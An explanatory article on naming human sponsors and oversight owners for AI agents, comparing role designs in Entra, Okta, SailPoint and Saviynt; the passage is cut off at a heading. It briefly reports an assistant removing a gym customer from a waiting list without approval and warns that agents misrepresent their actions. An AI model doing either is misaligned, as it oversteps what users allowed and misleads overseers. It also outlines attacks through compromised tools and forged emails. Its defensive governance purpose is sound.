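# Human Sponsors and Oversight Owners for Autonomous AI Agents

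## AI agents, their accounts and the people behind them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools and accounts, often without a person approving each step. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer support tickets, install software updates and process invoices. Because agents work inside systems that hold money and records, some organisations now assign named people to each agent. A sponsor is accountable for why the agent exists and whether it should continue, and an oversight owner for its configuration, access and security. The practice is new, but most of it comes from how organisations already manage accounts for staff and ordinary software.

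The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. In an agent, other software connects the model to the outside world. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide that six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, lists an agent's parts as the model, external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. Someone sets a goal and a trigger, such as the arrival of an email. The software passes the goal and any available information to the model, the model returns a next step, and the software carries it out and feeds back the result. This loop repeats until the task ends.

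In an invented example, a company's finance department runs an invoice-review agent. When a supplier's invoice arrives, the agent reads it, checks the supplier and its bank details against the supplier database, and proposes a payment. A clerk in accounts payable, the team that pays the company's bills, approves or rejects the proposal. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with contributors from Google, IBM and Intel among others, describes a similar agent that, unlike this one, can also pay small invoices by itself within strict limits.

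### Borrowed authority and an identity of its own

None of this works until the agent has access to the company's systems. An agent identity is the record and credentials those systems use to recognise a particular agent. A credential is the proof that goes with the record, such as a password, a cryptographic key, or a token that expires after a few minutes. A permission is a rule that allows an identity to perform one kind of action on one resource, such as reading the supplier database.

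An agent can borrow a user's permissions or hold its own. When a clerk signs in and asks for a review of the morning's invoices, the agent works with some of the clerk's permissions until the task is done. To work through invoices at night, when nobody is signed in, it needs its own permissions. Many agents have both kinds. The Coalition for Secure AI asks organisations to keep the two sets separate and, when an agent acts for someone, to use tokens that name the person as the subject and the agent as the actor. A system can then check both before accepting a request. In a sample rule from the coalition, the payment system accepts a request only if the agent has the invoice role, the person behind it is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on the approved list and the risk score is below 70.

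A cruder way to borrow the clerk's access is to give the agent the clerk's own password or run it inside the clerk's logged-in session. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two specialists at the US standards agency, describes this credential sharing as already common. The agent can then do everything the clerk can, and the logs show only the clerk. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online sign-in, calls the result "a black hole for accountability". If there is a bad payment proposal, nobody can tell from the logs whether the clerk or the agent made it.

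An agent's access should follow the principle of least privilege, which long predates AI agents. Microsoft says a software account should get the permissions it needs to perform its tasks, "and no more". The Australian Signals Directorate uses a hypothetical procurement agent to show the risk of granting too much access. The organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks that access once, at deployment. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action ran under a trusted identity. By the same reasoning, the invoice-review agent should be able to read invoices and supplier records and create a payment proposal. It does not need to edit a supplier's bank details or release money.

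An agent registry is an organisation's list of its agents, with their purpose, responsible people, access and status. The Australian Signals Directorate wants systems to refuse any agent that is missing from the registry, and wants staff to periodically compare the list with the agents that are actually running. An agent enters the registry during onboarding, which covers the steps from the request for an agent to its first action on real systems, including approval and the granting of access. From then on, the organisation has to watch the agent's security posture, meaning how exposed it is at a given time, judged by its permissions, credentials, monitoring and known weaknesses. Posture can worsen even if nobody decides to change anything. For example, a key that was secret at onboarding might later end up in a readable log file.

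### The precedent: staff accounts and service accounts

Staff accounts can follow a routine because the personnel department keeps a record of every employee. Employees get an account when they join, get different permissions when they change jobs, and lose the account when they leave. South describes SCIM, a standard protocol that carries these changes from personnel systems to a company's other systems. NIST's account-management control AC-2, reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires approval before anyone creates an account. It also requires that account managers be notified when a user leaves or transfers, within a time the organisation sets. *AC-2(3) Account Management*, a rule at the Texas university TAMU-CC, gives staff 24 hours to disable an account that has expired, no longer belongs to anyone, or has not been used for 180 days.

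Programs also have accounts, called service accounts. A nightly backup might use one, as might a website that reads from a database. A service account has no personnel record, so when the engineer who set it up moves to another team or company, the program keeps running and nothing prompts anyone to check whether it should.

Microsoft recommends documenting a service account before creating it, including its owner, purpose, expected permissions, risk assessment, review period and maximum lifetime. Microsoft's *Govern on-premises service accounts* gives the example of an account that connects a personnel web page to databases, including salary data. The account has an owner, a deputy and a review twice a year, but its lifetime is listed as "Unrestricted", so it will end only when a person decides to end it. To retire such an account, staff first block it from signing in and check that nobody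 complains before they delete it, which is sensible when an organisation cannot be sure who depends on the account.

Mistaken beliefs about these accounts can leave a company open to attack. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes a break-in at their company, Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure. In October 2023 an attacker stole credentials from Okta, Cloudflare's supplier of sign-in services. Cloudflare meant to replace all of its stolen credentials but missed one token and three service accounts, out of thousands, because staff wrongly believed they were unused. In mid-November an intruder used them to enter the company's wiki and bug tracker, where one of the accounts had administrator rights, and went on to view 120 code repositories. Cloudflare found no effect on customer data, but it replaced more than 5,000 credentials and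 kept much of its technical staff on the clean-up for over a month. Prince and colleagues blame the failure to replace the credentials and do not discuss who owned the accounts, so the case is only indirect evidence for naming owners, whose job would include knowing whether an account is in use.

Accounts for AI agents grew out of this practice. Microsoft ran some of its earlier agents on the same kind of account as any other application. South expects most companies in the near term to use an "enhanced service account", which is an ordinary service account with details of the agent's model, provider and version added.

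### What an agent changes

A service account usually runs a script, so a reviewer who reads the script and the list of permissions knows fairly well what the account will do. An agent's permissions show only what it could do, because the model picks the steps as it goes. It can therefore complete a task by taking a step its user never asked for. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report of an AI assistant that used a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The harm was small, but the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to set least privilege for an agent whose necessary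 actions are hard to predict at deployment.

Agents are also easy to make. An employee with no engineering background can describe a task in plain language, connect a mailbox and have a working agent within an afternoon. NIST observes that the quickest way to connect an agent is often a long-lived key to an outside service. Anyone who holds such a key can use it. An administrator normally had to set up a service account and could at least ask what it was for, but an employee may now build an agent without anyone asking about its purpose.

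Agents can also create other agents. The invoice-review agent might start one helper to convert currencies and another to score the risk of fraud. Authority then passes through a sequence of people and agents, called a delegation chain, and the clerk at the top may not know how long it is. The Coalition for Secure AI wants permissions to narrow at each step and never to exceed those of whoever delegated the task. South lists the lack of clear mechanisms for this narrowing as one of the field's unsolved problems. People can also create many similar agents. In Microsoft's identity system, every agent identity comes from a reusable template, so a company with five sales teams can use one template to give each team its own sales assistant.

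Specialists disagree about how far the older practice applies to agents. NIST sees familiar identity problems and wants organisations to build on existing standards. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, argues that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles, because an agent's configuration changes easily, copies of it can run side by side, and the same input can produce different outputs. The older practice still works well for naming accountable people: an owner, a purpose and a review date are as useful for an agent as for a backup script. The objection from Otsuka and colleagues matters at the review, because confirming that the invoice-review agent still has the right permissions reveals little about how it has used them.

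### Who can answer for an agent

Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome. It differs from responsibility, which falls on whoever carries out the task, and from liability, which means having to pay compensation or face a penalty under the law. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of its AI principles, treats the three terms as closely related but different, and adds that their meanings vary between cultures and languages. An organisation that uses them in a policy should therefore define them there.

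Suppose the invoice-review agent proposes paying the same invoice twice, and a clerk who has already checked forty proposals that morning approves it. The clerk is responsible for the check. The head of accounts payable is accountable for using an agent that produces proposals faster than clerks can read them. Contracts and law, not a name in the registry, determine whether the company can recover the money from the supplier or the software vendor.

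An agent cannot fill the accountable role, although some of the vocabulary suggests that it can. The Coalition for Secure AI wants agents to have "their own lifecycle, governance, and accountability", on a par with human users, but it goes on to describe attribution, in which logs tie each action to a particular agent and to whoever delegated the task. Attribution is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. An agent can generate an explanation of what it did, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents sometimes misrepresent their actions. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent has no legal personhood, that its identity derives from a person or an organisation, and that by default it may keep no memory between sessions. It also has no money of its own with which to compensate anyone, and no job to lose. Switching it off may stop the harm, but somebody still has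 to explain why it was running and on what terms.

A useful way to choose the people responsible for an agent is to ask who can change what it does. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI* ties each party's accountability to its role, its context and its ability to act. At the invented company, the head of accounts payable becomes the invoice-review agent's sponsor because they can decide that the finance department no longer wants the agent, or wants it to do less. A platform engineer, one of the people who run the company's shared computing systems, becomes the oversight owner because they can change the agent's configuration, replace its credentials and read its logs. The company enters both names in the agent registry before the agent reads its first real invoice.

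## Why an agent may need both a sponsor and an oversight owner

The invented company appointed two people because few people could judge alone both whether the invoice-review agent should exist and have the access it has, and whether it is configured and secured properly. The head of accounts payable can judge the first, because they know how many invoices arrive each month, how often the agent's proposals turn out wrong and whether the clerks could manage without it. The platform engineer can judge the second.

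Vendors of identity software, which manages accounts and permissions, disagree about whether to divide these questions between two people. Microsoft has the most fully developed design for dividing them.

### Sponsors, owners and managers in Microsoft Entra

Entra Agent ID is the part of Entra, Microsoft's account and sign-in system, that handles AI agents. It lets a person be an agent's sponsor, owner or manager. The sponsor is usually a team lead, product manager or other business user. The owner, who corresponds to the oversight owner, is usually a developer or IT specialist. Both roles apply to a particular agent or to the template it came from, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. Administrator roles are separate and let their holders manage agents across the whole organisation.

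The manager, who is the agent's superior on the organisation chart, has a smaller role. Some agents need a mailbox or a presence in Teams, Microsoft's chat software, so they have a user account as well as an agent identity. The manager can request access for that user account but cannot modify or delete the agent. The user account can also have its own sponsor, who can request access but cannot change the account. Microsoft recommends choosing the same person or group that sponsors the agent identity.

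The table lists each role's powers under Microsoft's current rules. In the table, "requesting access" means asking for an access package, a bundle of permissions that an approver can grant or refuse.

| | Sponsor | Owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory? | Yes, for every agent identity and blueprint | No | No |
| Change credentials and configuration | No | Yes | No |
| Request access | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the agent's user account |
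| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-enable the agent | No | Yes | No |
| Delete the agent | Yes, but only in a way that others can reverse | Yes, including permanently | No |
| Restore a deleted agent | No | Yes, unless the deletion was permanent | No |
| Name successors | Sponsors only | Sponsors and owners | No |

Microsoft requires a sponsor but not an owner, although it recommends assigning both when an agent is created. A plausible reason for the difference is that administrators can stand in for a missing owner but not for a missing sponsor. An administrator can replace any agent's credential, but has no way of knowing whether the finance department still wants its invoices reviewed. The drawback is that an agent can meet Microsoft's requirement while no particular person looks after its security.

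An agent's owner may not be a person. Microsoft allows a service principal, an account for software, to be an owner so that another program can modify or delete agents automatically. This is convenient for a company with hundreds of agents. But the company cannot hold a program accountable for a bad configuration, so it still needs to name a person as oversight owner.

For part of 2026, Microsoft's documentation was inconsistent about whether a sponsor could re-enable a disabled agent. In May, its page on the roles listed re-enabling as something owners could do and sponsors could not, but a few paragraphs later it listed "enabling and disabling agents" among sponsors' powers. In June, Microsoft instructed both owners and sponsors to select a disabled agent in its self-service portal and choose "Enable agent". Microsoft edited both pages in early September. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers*,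 from the change-tracking site Entra Diff, shows that Microsoft deleted the word "enabling" and added that sponsors cannot re-enable or restore agents. Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) shows a matching note in the portal instructions.

Under the current rule, a sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or an administrator can re-enable it. The edit probably corrected the page rather than adding a restriction, since the May version already contained this rule alongside the statement that contradicted it. The rule is sensible because a mistaken shutdown does less harm than a mistaken restart. If the head of accounts payable disables the invoice-review agent by mistake, clerks check invoices by hand for a while, but a head who could also re-enable it might restart it after the engineer had stopped it because of a stolen key. The drawback is that if an agent has no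 owner, its sponsor has to wait for an administrator to re-enable it.

Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) presents the results of about 460 tests of which roles and permissions allowed which actions, such as adding a credential or another owner. Sixty attempts succeeded. Sponsors could add further sponsors but had no other technical control, while blueprint owners could perform every action tested on a blueprint. These results independently support Microsoft's account of who controls credentials and configuration. The listed tests did not include disabling, re-enabling or deleting an agent, so Microsoft's documentation is the only evidence for those powers.

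The tests also showed that credentials exist only on the blueprint, and the researcher could not add them to an individual agent identity. An oversight owner who owns only the invoice-review agent's identity therefore cannot replace its credentials. The engineer has to own the blueprint, which gives them control over every agent created from it. If the company had used the same blueprint for a travel-expense agent, the engineer would control that agent too, whoever the agent registry listed for it. Using a separate blueprint for each purpose keeps the engineer's actual control close to what the registry shows.

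### What "owner" means in other products

Okta, the sign-in supplier from the Cloudflare case, gives all of an agent's owners the same role. Okta's *Add AI agents manually* defines owners as the administrators responsible for an agent's governance and lifecycle. A company can choose to name up to five people, or one group with at least two members, but it doesn't have to name any. Okta recommends at least two owners so that the agent always has one.

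Okta grants the ability to do technical work through administrator roles. Its "AI agent admin" can create, update and delete agents, and a different administrator reviews and certifies access. If an agent signs in with a client secret, which is a password for software, an administrator generates the secret and gives it to the agent's builder. An Okta owner's duties are therefore closest to a sponsor's. Administrators and builders not named in the owner field may do the oversight owner's work, although an owner who is already an administrator might do some of it.

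SailPoint sells software for governing who has access to what. Its *Managing AI Agents* asks for one primary owner, described as the person "responsible for this agent", and allows up to ten additional owners. One of the additional owners takes over if the primary owner's account becomes inactive, but until then they have no separate area of responsibility, so an agent's record can list eleven people while defining only one role.

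Saviynt, a Microsoft competitor, divides ownership in much the same way. According to its article *Every AI Agent Needs an Identity*, a company can assign each agent up to ten business owners and ten technical owners, which can be people or groups, and rank them. In the article's example, the finance engineering lead is the top-ranked business owner of finance agents on one of Amazon's platforms, and the cloud platform lead is the top-ranked technical owner. This business owner is an engineer, who may understand the agents very well but may not be able to tell the accounts team to stop using them.

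Microsoft also uses "owner" in another sense. In Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, a new owner can access and delete all of an agent's components and build in the same environment (Microsoft, 2026). Someone can have these builder's rights without any say over the agent's purpose or any duty to monitor its security.

| Product | Title | Who can hold it | Nearest role |
|---|---|---|---|
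| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Sponsor | Up to 100 sponsors, of which at most five are groups | Sponsor |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Owner | People or software accounts, but not groups | Oversight owner, if a person |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Owner | A person, possibly with co-owners | Builder, which is neither role |
| Okta | Owner | Up to five people, or one group | Mostly sponsor |
| SailPoint | Primary owner | One person | Both |
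| SailPoint | Additional owner | Up to ten people | Neither, until they take over |
| Saviynt | Business owner | Up to ten people or groups | Sponsor |
| Saviynt | Technical owner | Up to ten people or groups | Oversight owner |

These differences cause trouble when a company copies names from one product to another. The owner field in its registry will show who built each agent if the names come from Copilot Studio, but probably who answers for the agent's continued use if they come from Okta. A company with several of these products should define the two roles itself, then decide which field in each product corresponds to which role.

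### Arguments for separating the roles

Some support for two roles comes from outside the vendors. In *The Integrator Advantage*, a position paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) include both a business owner and a technical owner in the minimum set of controls. However, they did no field study and say their framework still needs testing in practice. Microsoft and Saviynt offer reasons and product features but no figures showing that agents with two accountable people cause fewer problems, so the case for separating the roles depends on how good the reasons are.

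An agent may need both a sponsor and an oversight owner, most obviously because the two jobs require different knowledge. People who understand why supplier checks matter seldom know how to replace a certificate, and the engineers who know how to replace one have little idea which of those checks the finance department could drop.

Decisions about access need both kinds of knowledge, though. The head of accounts payable can say that the agent has to read supplier records but may not understand what a particular permission allows. Compass Security found that Microsoft blocks agents from getting one powerful permission over other applications but allows a similarly named one that can do some of the same damage. Agents can also inherit permissions through their blueprint, and these do not appear on the agent identity itself. A sponsor who reads a list of permission names could miss both problems.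 The oversight owner therefore has to explain in plain language what the agent's access allows before the sponsor can answer for it.

A second consideration is how much damage an attacker could do with a stolen account. The head of accounts payable opens supplier emails all day, so an attacker has many chances to trick them. An attacker with a sponsor's rights could disable or delete the agent, which an owner or administrator could reverse, and could request more access, which an approver could refuse. An attacker with a blueprint owner's rights could act as the agent itself. In a Compass Security demonstration, acting as the agent was enough to gain administrator rights over an organisation's entire directory of accounts, because the agent had a far too powerful permission.

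If business users don't have technical rights, fewer accounts are this dangerous to lose. This is a reason to separate the rights, but it doesn't necessarily require two people. One person could have an everyday account with a sponsor's rights and a second, better-protected account for technical work.

The sponsor can also be a check on whoever built the agent. Builders want their agent to work, and broad access makes that easier. If another person has to give a business reason for the access, somebody will at least ask why an agent that reviews invoices needs to read contracts. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* warns that without assigned sponsors and owners, nobody is accountable when an agent accumulates excessive permissions or needs to be suspended.

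In Entra, this check has limits. An owner can request access for the agent without the sponsor, although an approver may still refuse. An owner can also re-enable an agent that the sponsor has disabled. According to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, an owner can add and remove sponsors, so a builder who owns an agent can replace the person meant to question their choices.

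A company that wants a real check has to add its own rules. It could require the sponsor's written agreement before anyone re-enables an agent that the sponsor disabled. It could also alert someone outside the engineering team whenever an owner removes a sponsor. Microsoft already advises customers to watch their audit logs for changes to agents, so this alert would add little work.

### Arguments for a single owner

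One argument for a single owner is that staff know whom to contact. A clerk who notices something odd about a payment proposal does not want to work out whether the problem lies in the agent's purpose or its configuration before calling someone. Microsoft also sometimes describes accountability in the singular. Its guide for developers says that each agent identity should have a designated party accountable for its actions, access and security posture, and then lists owners, sponsors and managers as ways to record this. A company with two roles can give clerks the same convenience by publishing one contact address that reaches both people.

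A single owner can also decide faster. If the finance department wants the agent to read a new type of document, one person can approve the idea and make the change. When the roles are split, the sponsor has to explain the need to the engineer, who has to find time for the work. The delay matters less in an emergency, at least in Entra, because either person can disable an agent without asking the other. Splitting the roles does slow down new access and restarts, but a short delay is usually worthwhile in those cases.

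The more serious objection is that two accountable people can blame each other. Suppose the invoice-review agent reads a forged email, accepts the bank details in it and proposes a payment to a criminal. The head of accounts payable says the engineer should never have let the agent take bank details from an email. The engineer says finance asked for this because suppliers often announce new details that way. Both are partly right, and each can use the other's mistake to avoid answering for their own.

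A single owner could not have that argument with a colleague, but could still blame the administrator who granted the permission or the builder who wrote the instructions, whether or not they have a formal title. The better remedy is to write down who decides what, especially where the roles overlap. For access, the sponsor could answer for whether the task needs the information, and the oversight owner for whether the permission is the narrowest one that provides it. After the forged email, the sponsor would have to explain why they wanted the agent to act on emailed bank details, and the engineer would have to explain why nothing compared those details with the supplier database. The company should also name a more senior person to settle disagreements.

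On balance, it is better to have a separate sponsor and oversight owner for an agent that can change records or influence payments. A company can deal with most of the drawbacks of separating the roles by writing a page of rules. Giving one person the knowledge and authority to fill both roles is much harder.

### The invoice-review agent under both designs

Suppose the finance department wants the agent to compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. Koch and Wellbrock list this as a suitable task for agents in smaller companies, and recommend human approval for work of this difficulty. Under the company's two-role design, the head of accounts payable requests the access, explaining that clerks now spend most of their mornings making the comparison by hand. The engineer finds that the obvious permission would give the agent access to the whole purchasing system,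 including contracts under negotiation, so they set up a read-only view of orders and deliveries instead.

Six months later, the company decides to send its invoices to an outside firm, and the head of accounts payable disables the agent. The deal falls through within weeks. The head of accounts payable cannot re-enable the agent, so they ask the engineer, who sees that the agent's certificate has expired and that the purchasing system has changed. The engineer fixes both problems before turning the agent on. Having to ask the engineer delays the finance department by a day, but it prevents the agent from restarting with an out-of-date configuration.

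Now suppose the company uses a single-owner design and makes the head of accounts payable the primary owner. They can still explain why the agent should read purchase orders, but the obvious permission looks fine to them. They might ask the engineer for advice, but the engineer would be giving it as a favour, because checking the agent is not part of the engineer's job. If the engineer is too busy that week, the agent gets access to the contracts.

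If the engineer is the primary owner instead, the agent gets narrow access and its certificate stays valid. But when the company starts sending its invoices to an outside firm, nobody has a reason to tell the engineer, and nothing is technically wrong. The agent keeps reading whatever still arrives in the old mailbox and proposing payments for invoices that the outside firm is also handling.

The company could fix the single-owner design by keeping the head of accounts payable as primary owner and recording the engineer as technical contact, with a written list of duties. This would work well, but it would be a two-role design. Because the second role would be recorded outside the product's own fields, the company would have to check for itself that the technical contact was still current.

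### When one person can hold both roles

Many agents start with one person in both roles. Microsoft notes that owners may be an agent's creators, and that creators often also serve as sponsors while an agent is unpublished. This is reasonable for a prototype that uses test data and that nobody else relies on. It can also be reasonable for what Koch and Wellbrock call a "read-first" agent, which can search, compare and draft but cannot write to the company's systems. Such an agent can still leak confidential information, so whether one person holds both roles should depend on what it reads. Microsoft says that sponsors of published agents typically come from the teams that use them, so publication is a natural time to separate the roles.

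A small company may have to give both roles to one person. In a firm of twelve people, the person who runs the finance software may also have set up the agent and have the authority to switch it off. If that person has both the authority and the technical skill, naming a second person would add little, particularly a colleague who would approve anything. Alternatively, the firm could share the roles with an outside IT supplier, since Microsoft allows guest users from outside the organisation to be sponsors or owners. The supplier's engineer could own the agent while someone at the firm sponsors it, although the supplier would then control the agent's credentials.

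Whoever holds both roles should not approve their own requests for access. Another person can approve them without knowing much about the agent, as long as they ask what each permission is for. Microsoft also advises having an identity administrator check an agent's sponsor, permissions and policies when the agent moves into production. This gives a lone owner an outside review, but only once.

The invented company should assign different people as sponsor and oversight owner for its invoice-review agent. The agent influences payments, a whole team depends on it, and the company has suitable people for both roles. If an engineer held both, the person who configured the agent would also decide how many of its wrong proposals the clerks should tolerate.

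If one person holds both roles, the registry should still list the roles in separate fields, with the same name in each. The company can then search for matching names to find agents that have nobody else to question how they work, and can review those agents again when they gain new access or a second team starts using them.

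## Assigning the accountable people when an agent is registered

Onboarding is a good time to appoint the invoice-review agent's sponsor and oversight owner, because the company can still reject the agent without interrupting anyone's work.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes a process the company could follow. The process is part of the Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, a framework for managing the accounts and credentials that software uses. Before deploying an agent, the organisation documents a business justification, designates a human owner, specifies the minimum access the agent needs, carries out a security review and enters the agent in a registry. The company could adapt these steps as a checklist, but they are not a proven method. Kurtz and Krawiecka assembled the framework from existing standards and proposals, and still want controlled studies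 of how it works in practice.

The company adapts it by splitting the human owner into a sponsor and an oversight owner. It also adds a step where both people must accept their roles and a final step where somebody must formally activate the agent.

### From the request to activation

Onboarding starts with a request that gives the business reason for the agent. For example, a finance department might write that the agent will check the supplier and bank details on about 900 invoices a month and propose payments for clerks to approve. "Automate invoice processing" would be too vague, because it could justify almost any permission. Anyone who later asks why the agent can read a particular database can check that access against the stated reason.

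Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest another use for a precise description. Software could compare an agent's riskier requests with the task in the registry, and block any that do not fit or refer them to a person. One example would be an invoice agent trying to email supplier records to an outside address. They say this design idea still needs testing, but a person who reads the agent's logs can already make the same comparison.

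The requester also proposes the accountable people. They should not enter their own name just because they are filling in the form. In this example, they propose the head of accounts payable as sponsor and the platform engineer as oversight owner. The engineer's manager must also agree, because looking after the agent will take up the engineer's working time.

Next, both people accept or refuse their assignments. Kurtz and Krawiecka do not list acceptance as a step, although elsewhere they want the human owner to be accountable "in substance, not merely form". Microsoft, Okta and SailPoint also leave it out of their instructions for creating agents. The company therefore sends each person a short description of the agent, its proposed access and their duties, and treats silence as a refusal. An explicit refusal can show that the agent is not ready. For example, the head of accounts payable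 might not accept until somebody has measured how often the agent's proposals are wrong.

The sponsor and the engineer then agree on the minimum access and write it down before the security review, so that the reviewer knows what to review. The reviewer should be someone other than the engineer, and should check how the agent signs in. For agents in production, Microsoft recommends a managed identity, a credential that its cloud platform handles so that no employee has to store a password. Microsoft accepts passwords and certificates for development and testing, and a hurried builder may leave one in place when the agent goes into production. The reviewer could also feed the agent test invoices with forged bank details. If the review leads to broader access, the sponsor has to accept again, because they agreed to something narrower.

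The agent then goes into the registry. Kurtz and Krawiecka want each entry to include the owner, business purpose, provisioning date, access, associated systems and next review date. The company records the two roles separately and adds the acceptance dates, the result of the security review and the agent's status.

| Field | Entry for the invoice-review agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Check supplier and bank details on incoming invoices and propose payments for clerks to approve |
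| Sponsor | Head of accounts payable, accepted 3 March |
| Oversight owner | Platform engineer, accepted 4 March |
| Access | Read incoming invoices and supplier records; create payment proposals |
| Systems | Invoice mailbox, supplier database, payment system |
| Security review | Passed 10 March |
| Provisioned | 11 March |
| Next review | 11 June |
| Status | Awaiting activation |

Creating an agent's identity does not always add the agent to the registry that administrators use. Microsoft's recommended toolkit for developers does both, but a developer who creates a blueprint directly through Microsoft's programming interface has to send a second request to the registry. If that request fails, the agent can have an identity and a sponsor but be missing from the registry. Microsoft advises developers to write both requests so that they are safe to repeat after a failure.

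Activating the agent is the last step. *SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) proposes that a new agent should normally start in an "established" state, in which it has a record but cannot sign in. It becomes active once the checks are complete. The company can therefore require whoever activates the agent to check first for two acceptance dates and a passed review, and to leave the agent inactive if any of them is missing.

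### When nobody names an accountable person

A busy engineer may skip a written procedure and go straight to creating the agent. Software can block the creation of an agent that has no accountable person, or it can fill in a name. The products described earlier handle a missing name in different ways.

| How the agent arrives | What happens if nobody chooses an accountable person |
|---|---|
| Entra, created by an ordinary signed-in user | That user becomes the sponsor |
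| Entra, created by an Agent ID administrator | No default sponsor, so creation fails |
| Entra, created by an automated service | No default sponsor, so creation fails |
| Copilot Studio | The agent's owner, usually its builder, becomes the sponsor |
| Okta, registered by hand | The agent has no owner |
| Okta, imported from another platform | The agent gets that platform's default owners, if an administrator has set any |
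| SailPoint, created by hand | The administrator has to select a primary owner to finish the form |
| Saviynt, with a matching rule | The rule assigns the owners |

Entra has the strictest requirement. Microsoft exempts administrators from becoming sponsors by default so that they do not unintentionally become responsible for individual agents. This is sensible because an administrator who creates forty agents for other departments may not know what they are for. Entra also does not add an ordinary user as a sponsor when that user names somebody else.

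An engineer can still end up in both roles without anyone deciding it. Microsoft automatically makes the creator of a blueprint its owner. If the platform engineer creates the blueprint and names no sponsor, the default can make them the sponsor too. Naming the head of accounts payable as sponsor when the blueprint is created takes a few seconds and avoids the problem.

Automated services carry a different risk, which is that a developer can hard-code one colleague as the sponsor of every agent the service creates. Microsoft's sample request for creating an agent identity includes the agent's name, its blueprint and a list of sponsors, and the colleague's identifier would go in that list. According to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*, a blueprint can normally have up to 250 agent identities, so this mistake could make one person accountable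 for 250 agents. It would be better for the service to look up the sponsor each time, for example from the team that asked for the agent.

Okta lets its customers decide whether to require owners, and an administrator can activate an agent that has none. This makes registration faster. Okta's *Enable AI agent imports for an app* explains that a company can import agents from another platform every few hours and register them all without anyone previewing them. A list of agents with some owners missing is better than no list, particularly for a company that has just discovered how many agents it has. But the import doesn't require anyone to add the missing owners later. A company can keep the fast import but forbid its administrators to activate any agent until two people have accepted ownership.

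### When the default sponsor is the builder

According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Studio automatically creates an Entra identity for each new agent and adds the agent's owner as its sponsor. Microsoft says this provides traceability and accountability for the agent's lifecycle. But the owner of a new agent is normally the person who built it, so the builder becomes the sponsor by default.

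Simform, a company that builds agents on Microsoft's cloud, reads the documentation the same way. It found no documented setting for choosing a different default sponsor in Copilot Studio, although somebody can change the sponsor afterwards. In June 2026, Microsoft still let customers turn off the automatic identities but described this option as temporary. Simform reports that the option ended in July.

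Suppose a clerk builds the invoice-review agent in Copilot Studio. Entra lists the clerk as sponsor, so a search for agents without a sponsor will not find this one. A month later, the whole accounts-payable team relies on it. The clerk has no authority to decide how many wrong proposals the department should tolerate, and would probably hesitate to switch off an agent their manager uses every day. The company has met Entra's requirement, but the person who can make these decisions may not know that the agent exists.

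The default is still better than an empty field, because the builder knows what the agent does and can at least tell an investigator who uses it. The default becomes a problem when other people come to depend on the agent and nobody updates the name.

The company can check the name at publication, when it should separate the two roles anyway. Copilot Studio attaches permissions for the agent's connectors (its links to other services) when the builder publishes the agent. According to Simform, Microsoft's data policies can block publication but not creation. The company cannot easily require a review before builders start a draft, but it can block publication until a suitable sponsor has accepted.

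The oversight owner's job is also narrower in Copilot Studio. Microsoft owns the blueprint and manages the credentials, and even a customer's administrators cannot obtain a sign-in token for the agent's Entra identity. This removes one way of stealing the agent's access. But the platform engineer cannot replace a credential and can be accountable only for the agent's configuration, connectors and monitoring. The registry entry should record this limit, or colleagues may expect the engineer to do something only Microsoft can do in an emergency.

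Until an update that began in August 2026, an agent made for Microsoft 365 Copilot could have only its creator as an owner, according to itelio's *M365 Copilot Agent now support multiple users*. Several people can now own an agent, all with equal editing rights. This helps when the creator is away, but a second editor is no more able than the first to decide whether the finance department should use the agent.

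### Groups as sponsors

A company can avoid depending on one person by making a group the sponsor. In Entra, an agent can have up to 100 sponsors, and at most five of them can be groups. Some agents also have a separate user account, which can have up to five sponsors, including groups of any kind.

For agent identities and blueprints, Microsoft accepts two kinds of group: dynamic groups, whose membership follows a rule such as "everyone in accounts payable", and Microsoft 365 groups with manually added members. It rejects security groups with manually added members, which companies commonly use to control access, and any group that can hold administrator roles.

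These limits have more to do with speed than with accountability. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that Entra must quickly find who is responsible for an agent, and that the accepted group types suit this kind of search. Groups that customers assigned under the earlier, looser rules still work. As of May, Microsoft planned to accept more types later in the year.

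Every member of a sponsoring group gets a sponsor's rights. If the company chose everyone in accounts payable, any clerk there could disable the invoice-review agent or change its sponsors. Five large groups could give these rights to hundreds of people, despite the limit of 100 sponsors. A dynamic group could also end up with no members if a reorganisation renamed the department. Microsoft's published limits, unlike Okta's, don't include a minimum number of members.

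Members of a group can also more easily assume that someone else is paying attention. The company could limit the Microsoft 365 group to the head of accounts payable and their deputy, and record the head in its own registry as the person who answers for the agent. The deputy could then stop the agent while the head is on holiday, but the head would clearly be the one who has to explain why it is still in use.

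### Assigning owners by rule

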